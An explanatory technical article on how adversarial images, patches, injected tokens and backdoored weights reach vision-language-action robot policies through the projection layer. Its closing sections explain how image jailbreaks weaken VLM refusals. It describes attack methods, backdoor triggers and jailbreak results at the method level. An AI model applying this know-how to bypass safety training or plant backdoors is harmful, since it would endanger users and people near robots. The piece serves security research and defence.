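# Adversarial inputs through the projection layer of vision-language-action models

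## How a vision-language-action model turns an image into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs the robot's next movements. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images and answers in text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting policy (the robotics term for whatever maps observations to actions) keeps much of what the VLM learned from the web about objects and words.

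A VLA also shares a weakness of image models. For more than a decade, researchers have been able to alter pictures so that a network misclassifies them badly while a person notices little or nothing. An adversarial input is one chosen to cause such an error. In a VLA, the result is a movement of the robot's arm rather than the wrong or harmful sentence a VLM would produce. In most designs, the image reaches the language model through a small component called the projection layer (also projector, adapter or connector), which converts visual features into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words.

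### One frame through OpenVLA

OpenVLA is a convenient model to trace, since its weights and code are open and, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), numerous later policies build on it. A team from Stanford, Berkeley, Google DeepMind, the Toyota Research Institute and other institutions introduced this seven-billion-parameter model in *OpenVLA* (2024). Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the whole computation in one line:

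y = f_act(f_llm([f_prj(f_v(x)), tok(c)]))

It works from the inside out. The camera image is x and the instruction is c. The vision encoder f_v turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and the projection layer f_prj maps those into the language model's vector space. The term tok(c) is the instruction after conversion into tokens, and the square brackets join the two lists into one sequence. The language-model backbone f_llm processes that sequence, and the action head f_act turns the result into y, the motor command. Hong and Ren (2026), in *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation*, give the size of the array at each stage:

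| Stage | Symbol | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image | x | 224 × 224 pixels |
| DINOv2 features | part of f_v(x) | 256 × 1,024 |
| SigLIP features | part of f_v(x) | 256 × 1,152 |
| Both sets, side by side | f_v(x) | 256 × 2,176 |
| Projected visual tokens | f_prj(f_v(x)) | 256 × 4,096 |
| Instruction of m tokens, after embedding | tok(c) | m × 4,096 |
| Input to the language model | [f_prj(f_v(x)), tok(c)] | (m + 256) × 4,096 |
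| Action | y | 7 |

The number 256 comes from the encoders. The OpenVLA model card lists versions that cut the image into squares 14 pixels wide, which gives 16 rows of 16. Papers call these squares patches, a word also used for a kind of attack. The model uses two encoders because they have different strengths. SigLIP learned by matching pictures with captions, so its features carry the meaning of what is in view, while DINOv2 learned from images without captions and carries more spatial detail. The evidence that the pair beats SigLIP alone is thin. In a test on eight tasks, removing DINOv2 lowered the success rate from 45.6% to 40.6%, with a standard error of more than five points on each figure.

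Training the encoders along with everything else made a much bigger difference. In early trials with two other VLMs, average success was 80.0% with a fine-tuned vision encoder and 46.7% with a frozen one. OpenVLA's encoders therefore differ from the public DINOv2 and SigLIP they started from, which matters to anyone trying to attack the robot using only the public versions.

The vectors then pass through the projection layer, which in OpenVLA is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a short stack of matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. The OpenVLA paper describes a two-layer projector for the VLM family that OpenVLA was built from, while Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, count three layers in OpenVLA itself. The version with two encoders does have three, which take each vector from 2,176 numbers to 8,704, then to 4,096, then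 to 4,096 again. Together they have about 71 million weights, or one percent of the model. The MLP processes each of the 256 vectors separately with the same weights, so every output still corresponds to a place in the image. A change in one corner can still affect the outputs for other places, because the vision encoders have already mixed information from across the whole image.

The outputs, called projected visual tokens, have the same length as word embeddings, and the language model processes them in the same way. Each token of the instruction selects one row from a fixed table, so text can reach only a finite set of points in the 4,096-dimensional space. A projected visual token is instead computed from the image, so it changes continuously with the pixels and can lie between word embeddings or far from them. This is why attackers can target these tokens directly.

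In the fusion stage, image, text and sometimes robot state influence one another, mostly through attention, which updates each vector in a sequence with a weighted mix of the others. OpenVLA places the visual tokens between the sequence's opening marker and the instruction, and its tokens can't attend to later ones. Every instruction token can therefore use information from the whole image, but the instruction can't affect the visual tokens.

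The backbone, Llama 2, then generates seven action tokens: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Each token stands for one of 256 bins. The OpenVLA team made room for them by overwriting the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary. The model picks the tokens one after another, so the probability of a whole action s is a product,

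p(s | x, c) = p(s₁ | x, c) · p(s₂ | x, c, s₁) · … · p(s₇ | x, c, s₁, …, s₆)

and an error in the first number can carry over into the other six. For position and rotation the bins span the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of the training data. If u is the centre of the chosen bin on a scale from −1 to 1, and q₁ and q₉₉ are those percentiles, the command is q₁ + ½(u + 1)(q₉₉ − q₁). A fooled model can pick the worst bin, but it can't order a single step larger than that range. In this original design f_act isn't a separate network at all, only the language model's output layer followed by a conversion table.

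The robot moves, the camera takes another frame, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a good consumer graphics card. OpenVLA has no memory of earlier frames, so an adversarial object stops affecting its actions once the object is out of view. By then, the arm may already be in the wrong position.

### Other ways to connect vision and language

The simplest connector is a linear map, which multiplies each visual vector by a single matrix. PaliGemma, the Google VLM inside the pi-0 family of robot policies, uses a linear connector. MLPs are also common. OpenVLA and its descendants use them, and *JEPA-WAM* (2026) describes a policy with a two-layer projector that reduces a frozen encoder's features from 1,024 numbers to 896. Both kinds of connector produce one token per image square.

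A Q-Former, the connector in the VLM BLIP-2, compresses the image instead. It uses attention to collect information from the image features into a fixed set of learned query vectors, and passes on only the queries' outputs. Few current policies seem to put a Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. The 2025 survey mentions a design that uses InstructBLIP, a VLM with this kind of query interface. *Action QFormer* (2026) uses 16 such queries, but sends their outputs to the action head rather than the language model.

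With cross-attention connectors, extra layers inside the language model retrieve image features while it processes the words, so no visual tokens enter the text sequence. RoboFlamingo inherits this design from OpenFlamingo, the open VLM it builds on. By 2024, the OpenVLA team observed, newer open VLMs had converged on projected tokens. The team's own comparison of backbones is loosely consistent with this trend. LLaVA, which projects tokens, did about as well as the cross-attention model IDEFICS-1 in scenes with a single object, and beat it by 35 percentage points on tasks where the robot had to choose the object named in the instruction. The two VLMs differ in many other ways, so the connector may explain little of this gap.

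Current policies that use cross-attention usually apply it later in the pipeline. In GR00T N1, SmolVLA and InternVLA-M1, it links the backbone to the action head, according to *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026). Knowing that a robot policy uses cross-attention is therefore not enough to determine how images enter its language model. Knowing its backbone is more informative, and only a few backbones are common. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, PaliGemma, Prismatic (OpenVLA's starting point) and SmolVLM as the usual ones, most of them with two to four billion parameters.

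### Action tokens and continuous actions

The pi-0 policy, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a VLM backbone but does not need action tokens. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the pi-0 family as pairing PaliGemma with a smaller network, the action expert, which generates a chunk of continuous movements by flow matching. In the common form of that method, training blends a recorded chunk A with random noise ε as τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ is between 0 and 1. Given this blend and the backbone's internal state, the network learns to predict the direction from noise to action, A − ε. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until it reaches a usable chunk.

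An adversarial image follows the same route through both designs up to the backbone, then a different one after it. An attack that tries to make a certain action token more likely has no equivalent target in pi-0. Its successor, pi-0.5, which is still a common base for fine-tuning in late 2026, combines the two designs by training on discrete tokens first and adding a continuous action expert afterwards.

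OpenVLA also has a continuous variant, OpenVLA-OFT. Kim and colleagues replaced the action tokens with an MLP head that predicts the numbers directly, had it output eight steps at once, and made attention bidirectional so that the visual tokens can depend on the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT generates actions 26 times faster than OpenVLA. Kim and colleagues found that plain regression did about as well as diffusion, a relative of flow matching. However, *VLANeXt Family* (2026) reports that in its own controlled tests, flow matching outperformed regression once the rest of the policy had improved. In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT carries out all eight steps before it processes another image, so a single bad image can determine eight movements.

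### One backbone, several bodies

A robot's embodiment is its body: its arm or legs, gripper, cameras and control interface. OpenVLA can control more than one embodiment largely because of its training data, which came from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of robot recordings from many laboratories. When the OpenVLA team used it, the pool held more than 70 datasets and two million trajectories. The team kept the manipulation datasets that had a third-person camera and a single arm, and trained the model on 970,000 trajectories.

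Arms with quite different joints can share this action format because its seven numbers describe how the gripper should move, and each robot's own controller handles the joints. The conversion from bins to real distances uses each dataset's own percentiles, so the same token can produce a longer movement on one robot than on another. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a more flexible arrangement in Octo, a much smaller policy with 93 million parameters that supports several action formats.

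Training on many robots helps even when the test involves only one. BridgeData V2 is a dataset of 50,365 demonstrations on a small arm called the WidowX. On eight WidowX tasks, OpenVLA, which was trained on data from many robots, had a success rate of 76.3%, compared with 45.6% for the same VLM trained on BridgeData V2 alone. On the full set of 17 tasks, OpenVLA reached 70.6%, compared with 50.6% for Google's larger RT-2-X and 20.0% for Octo.

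OpenVLA still cannot control every robot. The team fine-tuned it for setups with the Franka Panda, a popular research arm, using 10 to 150 new demonstrations per task, and average success in the tabletop setup was 67.2%. Training only a set of added weights, equal to 1.4% of the model, worked about as well as retraining everything, so a policy for a new arm can stay very close to the public original. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a motion one arm can perform may be out of reach for another.

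### The vocabulary of attacks, and the LIBERO benchmark

An adversarial perturbation changes a clean image x into an image x′ in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than some small ε. The attacker normally needs access to the camera feed or the image file. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that someone can print and leave in the scene. It can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but its area is limited. Lu and colleagues study universal patches, where a single pattern has to work across frames, positions and viewing angles.

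The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the changes they make. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A grey-box attacker knows part of the model, such as the public vision encoder that the policy started from. A black-box attacker knows none of the internals and must either query the model and observe its outputs, or build the attack on a different model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target model, called the victim. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows which defence the attack has to defeat.

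The usual measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task; the failure rate is one minus this. Some tests also count partial progress. OpenVLA's WidowX results, for example, include half a point on certain tasks for steps such as moving towards the right object.

Most attack results come from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with one robot, a Franka Panda arm. Researchers commonly use four of its suites, each with ten tasks and 50 human demonstrations per task. LIBERO-Spatial varies the layout of the objects, LIBERO-Object varies the objects themselves, and LIBERO-Goal varies what the robot has to do with them. LIBERO-Long has longer tasks that vary all three. Researchers usually fine-tune a separate policy on each suite and test it on the same ten tasks, so a high score shows little beyond competence at tasks the policy was trained on.

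Kim and colleagues report average success rates of 76.5% for fine-tuned OpenVLA, 94.2% for pi-0 and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, whose full version also receives wrist-camera images and the robot's joint state. OpenVLA fails in nearly a quarter of its trials without an attack, so a 60% failure rate under attack is a rise of about 36 points for OpenVLA and 57 for OpenVLA-OFT.

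## What it means to inject content through the projection layer

Every camera image passes through the projection layer, so loosely speaking, any image attack on a VLA is an injection through the projector. The phrase is useful only when it is clear what the attacker changes. It can refer to four different attacks, all of which are easy to confuse with a fifth, placing readable text in the scene.

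| What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | How realistic for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, so that the projected tokens move away from their clean values | Weights of the encoder and projector, or a good surrogate, plus a way into the camera's view or feed | Plausible, especially with public weights |
| Pixels, so that the tokens match those of a chosen target | The same | Plausible but harder |
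| The token vectors themselves | Access to the software between projector and language model | Rare, and such access usually allows something simpler |
| The projector's weights | Control over the model's training or distribution | Plausible, since many teams start from downloaded models |
| Readable text in the scene | A printer | Easy to try, if the policy reads text at all |

### Attacks through the pixels

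For a clean image x, the projected visual tokens are h(x) = f_prj(f_v(x)). In the simplest attack, the attacker looks for a small change to the pixels, δ, that makes h(x + δ) as different as possible from h(x). The attacker doesn't aim for particular tokens, so they can expect the robot to fail but can't choose how. Computing δ requires access to f_v and f_prj, but not to the language model or the action head. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) assumes exactly this grey-box access to OpenVLA.

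To match a target, the attacker picks a set of tokens t, such as those of another photograph, and looks for a δ that brings h(x + δ) close to t. A robot facing an empty table might then receive tokens resembling those of a table with a cup on it. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) applies this idea to VLMs. Matching a target gives the attacker more control than moving the tokens in any direction away from those of the clean image, but it is harder because the tokens must end up close to t, and the permitted pixel changes may not be enough.

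Someone who can alter individual pixels in a robot's camera feed can often replace the whole frame, for example with an old recording. A barely visible perturbation is therefore useful mainly when a person or a detector is also monitoring the feed. An outsider with no access to the feed has to put something in front of the camera, so printed patches are the more realistic version of both attacks.

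Readable text can also come from a printed sheet, and it passes through the same encoder and projector. But if a note on the table says "put the cup in the bin" and the robot does so, the vision system has worked correctly, and the policy has made the mistake of treating the note as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights or gradients, and the note should still work in another typeface. An adversarial pattern depends on the exact arrangement of its pixels and usually has no meaning a person could read.

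### Writing tokens directly

Researchers first studied direct writing in text models. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), the attacker leaves an open model's weights unchanged and optimises some of its input vectors, which need not correspond to any word. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) calls such attacks considerably more powerful than attacks limited to real tokens. It says most threat models left them out because commercial interfaces usually accept only text, and because vectors optimised for one model don't carry over directly to another, since each model has its own embedding space.

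Some interfaces now accept vectors as well. vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, can pass precomputed image embeddings straight to the language model. Operators have to switch this feature on, and vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs* tells them to do so only for trusted users. The stated reason is that vectors of the wrong shape can crash the engine, not that vectors of the right shape might be adversarial. vLLM also limits how much memory a client's embeddings may take up, but not their values. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists a memory-corruption flaw, *CVE-2025-62164*, in how some vLLM versions loaded prompt embeddings from users. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* describes a setup for LLaVA in which one worker encodes the image and sends the embeddings over the network to another.

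So the access exists, at least on servers, but an intruder with that access on a robot will usually have better options. NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) describes a flaw in LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library, that lets anyone who can reach the policy server over the network run arbitrary code on it. The intruder could then send false motor commands without calculating any adversarial tokens.

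### Tampering with the weights

Altered weights can contain a backdoor. The model works normally until a certain trigger appears in the image, and then produces the output the attacker chose. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors placed only in the projector, which is a small part of a VLM. Their attacker controls the fine-tuning data and procedure, while the encoder and language model stay frozen. They tried six kinds of backdoor in two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, on an image-captioning task. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 91% to 99% of images with the trigger.

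The closest evidence for robots comes from *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which studies an attacker who plants a backdoor in a public VLA before anyone downloads it. Users normally fine-tune such a model on their own clean data, which could erase the backdoor. In OpenVLA-OFT, this fine-tuning changed the vision encoder, projector and language model 100 to 1,000 times less than it changed the action head. Zhou and colleagues therefore put the backdoor in those three parts, with an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger. After clean fine-tuning, the model completed 92% to 98% of its trials on the four LIBERO suites without the trigger and at most 5.4% with it. On a real Franka arm, the trigger reduced average success from 28.3% to about 5%, though even an untampered model averaged only 29.3% on the same tasks.

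Zhou and colleagues altered all three parts together, so their result doesn't show how much the projector contributed. An attacker who wanted to reach many models might prefer to tamper with the encoder. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) points out that other models built on a tampered encoder inherit its backdoor, while backdoors that alter the projector and language model don't spread this way.

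### Continuous inputs and the gap between images and words

An attacker who can use only text has to choose from a finite vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) describes the search for the best suffix as a combinatorial problem with exponentially many solutions. The model's gradient shows which direction an embedding should move, but there may be no token in that direction. According to *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), text attacks therefore commonly rely on coordinate-by-coordinate search or genetic algorithms, while image attacks can use ordinary gradient steps.

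Pixels are discrete too, since each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255. But neighbouring values give nearly the same image, whereas swapping one word for another is a much larger change. An attacker can therefore treat pixels as continuous, follow the gradient and round the values at the end with little effect on the result.

Images can produce only some of the possible values of the projected visual tokens. In OpenVLA, an image has 150,528 pixel values, while its 256 tokens contain 1,048,576 numbers. Small pixel changes can therefore move the tokens in at most about one seventh of the dimensions. An attacker who writes the token vectors directly can move them in all dimensions, so direct writing is strictly more powerful than any attack through the pixels.

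The part of the space that images reach is far from the word embeddings. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) sampled 10,000 projected tokens from photographs for each of three LLaVA-type VLMs and compared them with the language model's word embeddings. Most were nearly orthogonal to the word embeddings, with a cosine similarity close to 0 (vectors in the same direction have a similarity of 1). *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that, for most image squares, even the best-matching word had a similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have a best match of about 0.06 among 32,000 other random directions.

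The tokens still carry meaning the language model can use. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* also finds that, by the language model's output layer, the words closest to a visual token often fit that part of the picture. *LatentLens* (2026) finds visual tokens easier to interpret when they are compared with the representations of words inside a phrase rather than with the embedding table. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports partial alignment with the word embeddings even at the input. However, *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) finds that image and text tokens occupy different narrow cones of directions and stay apart inside the model. These studies use different measures, so the size of the gap between visual and text tokens depends partly on the method.

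The gap between image and text embeddings also depends on the connector. *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate* (2024) finds a smaller gap with an MLP than with a Q-Former. The connector in *AlignVLM* (2025) makes each visual token a weighted average of text embeddings, which keeps the token within their convex hull. The weights vary continuously, so an attacker can still follow gradients. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) argues that a separate encoder and projector always leave a gap at the embedding layer, and that a shared vocabulary for images and text removes it. In a design like that, a pixel change would have no effect unless it was large enough to switch an image token to a different vocabulary entry.

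Ordinary photographs also produce tokens far from every word embedding, so a defender can't identify an adversarial image by that distance alone.

### How small pixel changes add up

For a small δ, calculus gives a good approximation of how far the tokens move:

h(x + δ) − h(x) ≈ J_prj · J_v · δ

J_v is the Jacobian of the vision encoder, a table of how much each output feature changes when each pixel value changes slightly. J_prj is the projector's Jacobian, calculated at the features of the clean image. In OpenVLA, J_v has 557,056 rows and 150,528 columns. J_prj splits into 256 blocks, one per token, because the projector processes each token separately.

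Suppose the attacker wants to increase some quantity L that depends on the tokens, such as their distance from a fixed reference. Multiplying the gradient of L by the two Jacobians gives a number gᵢ for each pixel value, and changing each pixel value by a small amount δᵢ changes L by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the best choice is to raise each one by ε where gᵢ is positive and lower it by ε where gᵢ is negative. This increases L by about ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|.

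A simple linear example shows how large this sum can get. Imagine that one number in one projected token is a weighted sum of all 150,528 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. With a limit of 4/255, which is hard to see, the worst case is

150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36

If the same small changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel out, and the typical shift is only

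√150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006

The chosen pattern is about 388 times as effective as noise of the same strength. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values, so doubling the image's width and height would double it. The worst-case shift is also large in absolute terms. If pixel values varied independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the weighted sum would have a standard deviation of only about 0.11 across images.

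A patch can produce the same shift by changing fewer pixels more strongly. If it can change each pixel value under it by 0.5 on average, it needs to cover about 3% of the image, or a square roughly 40 pixels wide.

Optimised changes also make OpenVLA fail far more often than random noise does. Zhang and colleagues measured an average failure rate of 23.5% on clean images. Under the same 4/255 limit, random noise raised the average to about 25%, while optimised changes raised it to between 88% and 100%.

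Real networks aren't linear, however, so the Jacobians change as the image changes. Attackers therefore usually take several small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. Normalisation layers in the encoder also rescale the features, which can keep a shift from growing in proportion to the pixel change. The weights are also far from equal.

A large shift in the tokens may not change the robot's movement, because the language model may be insensitive to shifts in that direction or the correct action bin may remain the most likely one. A much smaller shift in a sensitive direction can have a larger effect. The example also leaves out the camera, lighting and image compression, and it covers only one frame. The robot receives a new image several times a second, and a perturbation calculated for one frame may not work on the next.

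### Is the projector itself weak?

The token shift depends on the product of the encoder's and projector's Jacobians, so its size alone isn't enough to tell which of the two is responsible. The encoder may have distorted the features badly, with the projector only passing the distortion on. Or the encoder's errors may be modest but lie in directions that the projector amplifies. A projector could also reduce an error by mapping the affected features close to zero.

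There is decent evidence that the encoder affects robustness. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) takes encoders that have been through adversarial training (training on attacked images) and fits a linear map from each one's features to those of CLIP, a widely used encoder. Under attack with a limit of 1/255, the smaller encoders fell below 60% accuracy on every dataset, while the two largest kept their robustness. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the better encoders' advantage to adversarial pretraining on web-scale data. The map was linear in every case, so the differences probably come from the encoders. But it maps to CLIP's feature space, not a language model's, so the test provides little evidence about projectors. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares whole VLMs with four different encoders and the same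 language model, but each new encoder needs a newly trained projector, so both parts change at once.

The more informative experiment would keep one encoder and change the projector. Researchers would freeze the encoder and the language model, train a linear projector, an MLP and a Q-Former on the same data, and check that all three perform about equally well on clean images. They would then attack each version twice, once with images optimised against the encoder alone and once with images optimised through that version's own projector. If all three failed about equally often in both tests, the projector would only be passing on the encoder's weakness. If one failed much less often, even on images optimised through it, the choice of projector would itself affect robustness. For a VLA, they should measure the robot's success rate, because a shift in the tokens may not change its actions.

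Nobody seems to have published this experiment for a robot policy, though some papers cover parts of it. *PaliGemma* (2024) compares a linear connector with an MLP on clean images. When only the connector was trained in the first stage, the linear version averaged 70.7 and the MLP 69.7, so matching the two on clean performance should be easy. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trains only the projector between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model, then tests one of the resulting models with noise and with changes in brightness and saturation. It doesn't test optimised perturbations, and in the linear example random noise was 388 times weaker than the worst case. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) estimates how much information connectors lose, including connectors that compress the image into fewer tokens. Compression might remove part of a perturbation, but it might also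 remove details the robot needs.

The encoder is probably a larger problem than the projector. It is much deeper, and it is where a change in one part of the image spreads to the rest. Still, the projector's training can make it more fragile. Liu and colleagues made small, deliberately harmful changes to the weights of clean and backdoored LLaVA-1.5 projectors while the models processed clean images. As the permitted changes grew, performance fell more in the backdoored versions, even though the encoder was the same. They changed weights, not pixels, so it is unclear whether a projector that is fragile in this sense is also more vulnerable to adversarial images.

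## How images weaken refusal in vision-language models

Chat models usually go through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and many add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to give answers that people prefer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request.

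In the first VLMs that researchers attacked, the language model had learned to refuse before anyone connected it to a vision encoder. For example, MiniGPT-4's developers froze its language model, Vicuna, while training the projection layer. Vicuna had therefore learned to refuse only from written examples, but it now also received vectors that no word produces.

### The first attacks, in 2023

Three papers from the summer of 2023 showed that images could bypass these refusals. The models they tested are now several generations old, but later work still builds on the papers' methods.

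In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues attacked three open VLMs, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter, with white-box access. They used gradients from the language model's output to adjust an image's pixels so that the model would start its answer with a chosen toxic phrase. A model that starts this way tends to continue in the same way. The attack succeeded every time on all three models.

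The success criterion was lenient, however, because any answer containing the chosen toxic word counted as a success. In the text-only tests, an answer that opened with an insult and continued "I'm kidding, of course" passed the same check.

Attacks that could change only the text did much worse. Against Vicuna, the better of two methods succeeded at most 8% of the time. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this showed real robustness, so they tested the search methods on problems with known solutions. They built these problems for the small model GPT-2, using brute force to find the solutions, and the better method solved only 11% of them. They conjectured that a stronger search would break text-only models too.

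They also found LLaVA easier to attack than the other two. The average change to the image, measured as a Euclidean distance, was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others. They call this a tenfold difference in vulnerability, but the averages differ by a factor of only three to five. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the connector. LLaVA had a linear projector and MiniGPT-4 a Q-Former, but the two models also had different vision encoders, and LLaVA's developers had fine-tuned its language model while MiniGPT-4's stayed frozen.

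Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, also had white-box access, but wanted a single image that would work with many requests. They optimised it to make 66 derogatory sentences more likely, then paired it with 40 harmful instructions that they hadn't used in the optimisation. On MiniGPT-4, the image raised compliance with requests to demean a group of people from 26.2% to 78.5%. It also weakened refusal well beyond the kind of text it was optimised for, raising compliance with requests about violence or crime from 50.1% to as much as 87.3%.

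With an ordinary picture and no attack, MiniGPT-4 already complied with half of the violent or criminal requests, so the attack had less refusal to overcome than one would expect of an "aligned" model.

Qi and colleagues ran the same optimisation on text, using as many text tokens as the image would have occupied. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and did worse in all four categories than an image attack with no pixel limit. They did not conclude that images are inherently more vulnerable than text, since better text search might narrow the gap. Shortly after their paper, a text attack appeared that could jailbreak a broad range of language models, much as Carlini and colleagues had conjectured.

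*Jailbreak in pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) describes an attack that needs much less access. The attacker needs to know only the vision encoder, often a public version of CLIP, and does not need access to the language model. The attacker splits a harmful request in two, leaving a vague question in the text and putting its subject in the image. A harmless-looking picture is then optimised until its CLIP features closely match those of a picture that shows the subject openly.

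The attack was tested with 6,400 queries to two models, across eight categories of prohibited content. With the most effective kind of target, it worked 87.0% of the time on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, as judged by three people who did not see the inputs. When the attackers matched the image to the features of a written description instead, the success rate fell below 1% on both models. Shayegani and colleagues attribute the drop to the modality gap, since an image pushed towards text features ends up far from where real images lie. They also warn against treating LLaMA-Adapter V2 as safer, because it understands images less well in general.

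In these tests the user is the attacker. Shayegani and colleagues also tested a situation closer to the one a robot faces, in which an honest user makes an ordinary request and the attacker supplies only the image. When the user asked for help with a cover letter, a message or an email, the hidden content in the image changed LLaVA's answer as the attacker intended in up to 81% of trials on average. The figure for LLaMA-Adapter V2 was 42%.

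### Safety training that covered only text

Shayegani and colleagues argue that refusal fails because safety training covered only text. The model has learned to refuse a harmful request written out in full, but not one that arrives partly as projected visual tokens. If this is right, safety training that includes images should restore refusal.

Fine-tuning on safety data that includes images can greatly reduce unsafe answers when the images are ordinary. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, gave the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 harmful requests paired with harmless pictures, and 61.53% of its answers were unsafe. After fine-tuning with VLGuard, one such dataset, the rate fell to 2.03% with one training recipe and 0.23% with another. The rate for the larger LLaVA-1.5 fell from 31.80% to about 1%.

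Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, used another method to test whether refusal depends on the kind of visual features present during training. If it does, features from a different layer of the vision encoder should weaken refusal. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 24 layers, and the projector normally receives features from the second-to-last. The researchers gave the projector features from other layers instead, leaving the image, the request and the model's weights unchanged. The images were harmless and contained no adversarial perturbation.

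The table gives their averages for LLaVA-1.5 on 100 combinations of a harmful request and a safe image, as judged by Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text. Retraining here means further RLHF using features from the layer being tested. It changed only the language model; the encoder and projector stayed frozen. The last column comes from a separate test, done before retraining, that used ordinary questions about pictures.

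| Encoder layers | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers after retraining | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 75.38% | 45.15% | 24.80% |
| 9 to 16 | 70.00% | 47.50% | 47.25% |
| 17 to 24 | 48.50% | 21.25% | 74.14% |

The choice of layer clearly affects safety, and training on a layer's features recovers part of the lost safety. But the highest rates are the least informative, because with features from the first eight layers, the model answers only a quarter of ordinary questions correctly. It has lost much of its general ability as well as its ability to refuse.

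Some of the answers that Llama Guard flagged were also harmless in practice. In one, the model claimed it could do what the user had asked but gave no instructions. A second scoring model, trained on human preferences, rated the answers from early layers better on average than those from late ones. The late layers are more worrying because the model still interprets images well there and gives unsafe answers about half the time.

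An outsider can't exploit this with a picture, because choosing the layer requires control of the software that runs the model. Engineers are more likely to cause the problem by accident. They sometimes stop an encoder early to save time, and a model that passed its safety tests with features from one layer may behave differently with features from another.

Gaps in training can't be the whole explanation, though. The VLGuard tests used ordinary, blank and noisy images, none of them optimised against the retrained model. An attacker with white-box access can search for inputs the training missed, and adding images to the training data may only make that search harder. Qi and colleagues attacked a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, which had gone through RLHF on test prompts designed to elicit harm. Before the attack, 9.2% of its answers to a standard set of provocative prompts were rated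 toxic, compared with 34.8% for MiniGPT-4. A white-box image attack raised LLaVA's share to 52.3%. Text jailbreaks also suggest that training gaps aren't the whole explanation, because they break refusal using text, which safety training did cover.

### The shift caused by any image

Refusal might also fail because adding an image changes the language model's internal state, whatever the image shows. Liu and colleagues tested this with 1,110 harmful requests from the VLSafe dataset, each paired with a harmless picture that isn't needed to answer it. They gave every request to three VLMs in five forms and recorded the share of unsafe answers, as judged by another language model.

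| Input | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with its picture | 61.53% | 31.80% | 57.09% |
| Request with a blank image | 56.87% | 38.51% | 52.36% |
| Request with a noisy picture | 57.21% | 32.88% | 55.29% |
| Request with a written caption | 5.52% | 1.25% | 5.32% |
| Request alone | 1.91% | 0.68% | 4.13% |

The content of the picture made little difference. A blank image weakened refusal nearly as much as a photograph did, and on the larger LLaVA it had a larger effect. Describing the picture in words had only a small effect, so the problem lies in the form of the input. The comparison also rules out the explanation that visual training eroded the language model's refusals, because they were almost intact when the same weights received only text.

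Adding an image has a weaker effect when the request is already a jailbreak. On 330 jailbreak prompts collected from the web, the smaller LLaVA gave unsafe answers 12.73% of the time without an image and 21.52% with one. The effect seems strongest for blunt requests that the model would otherwise refuse easily.

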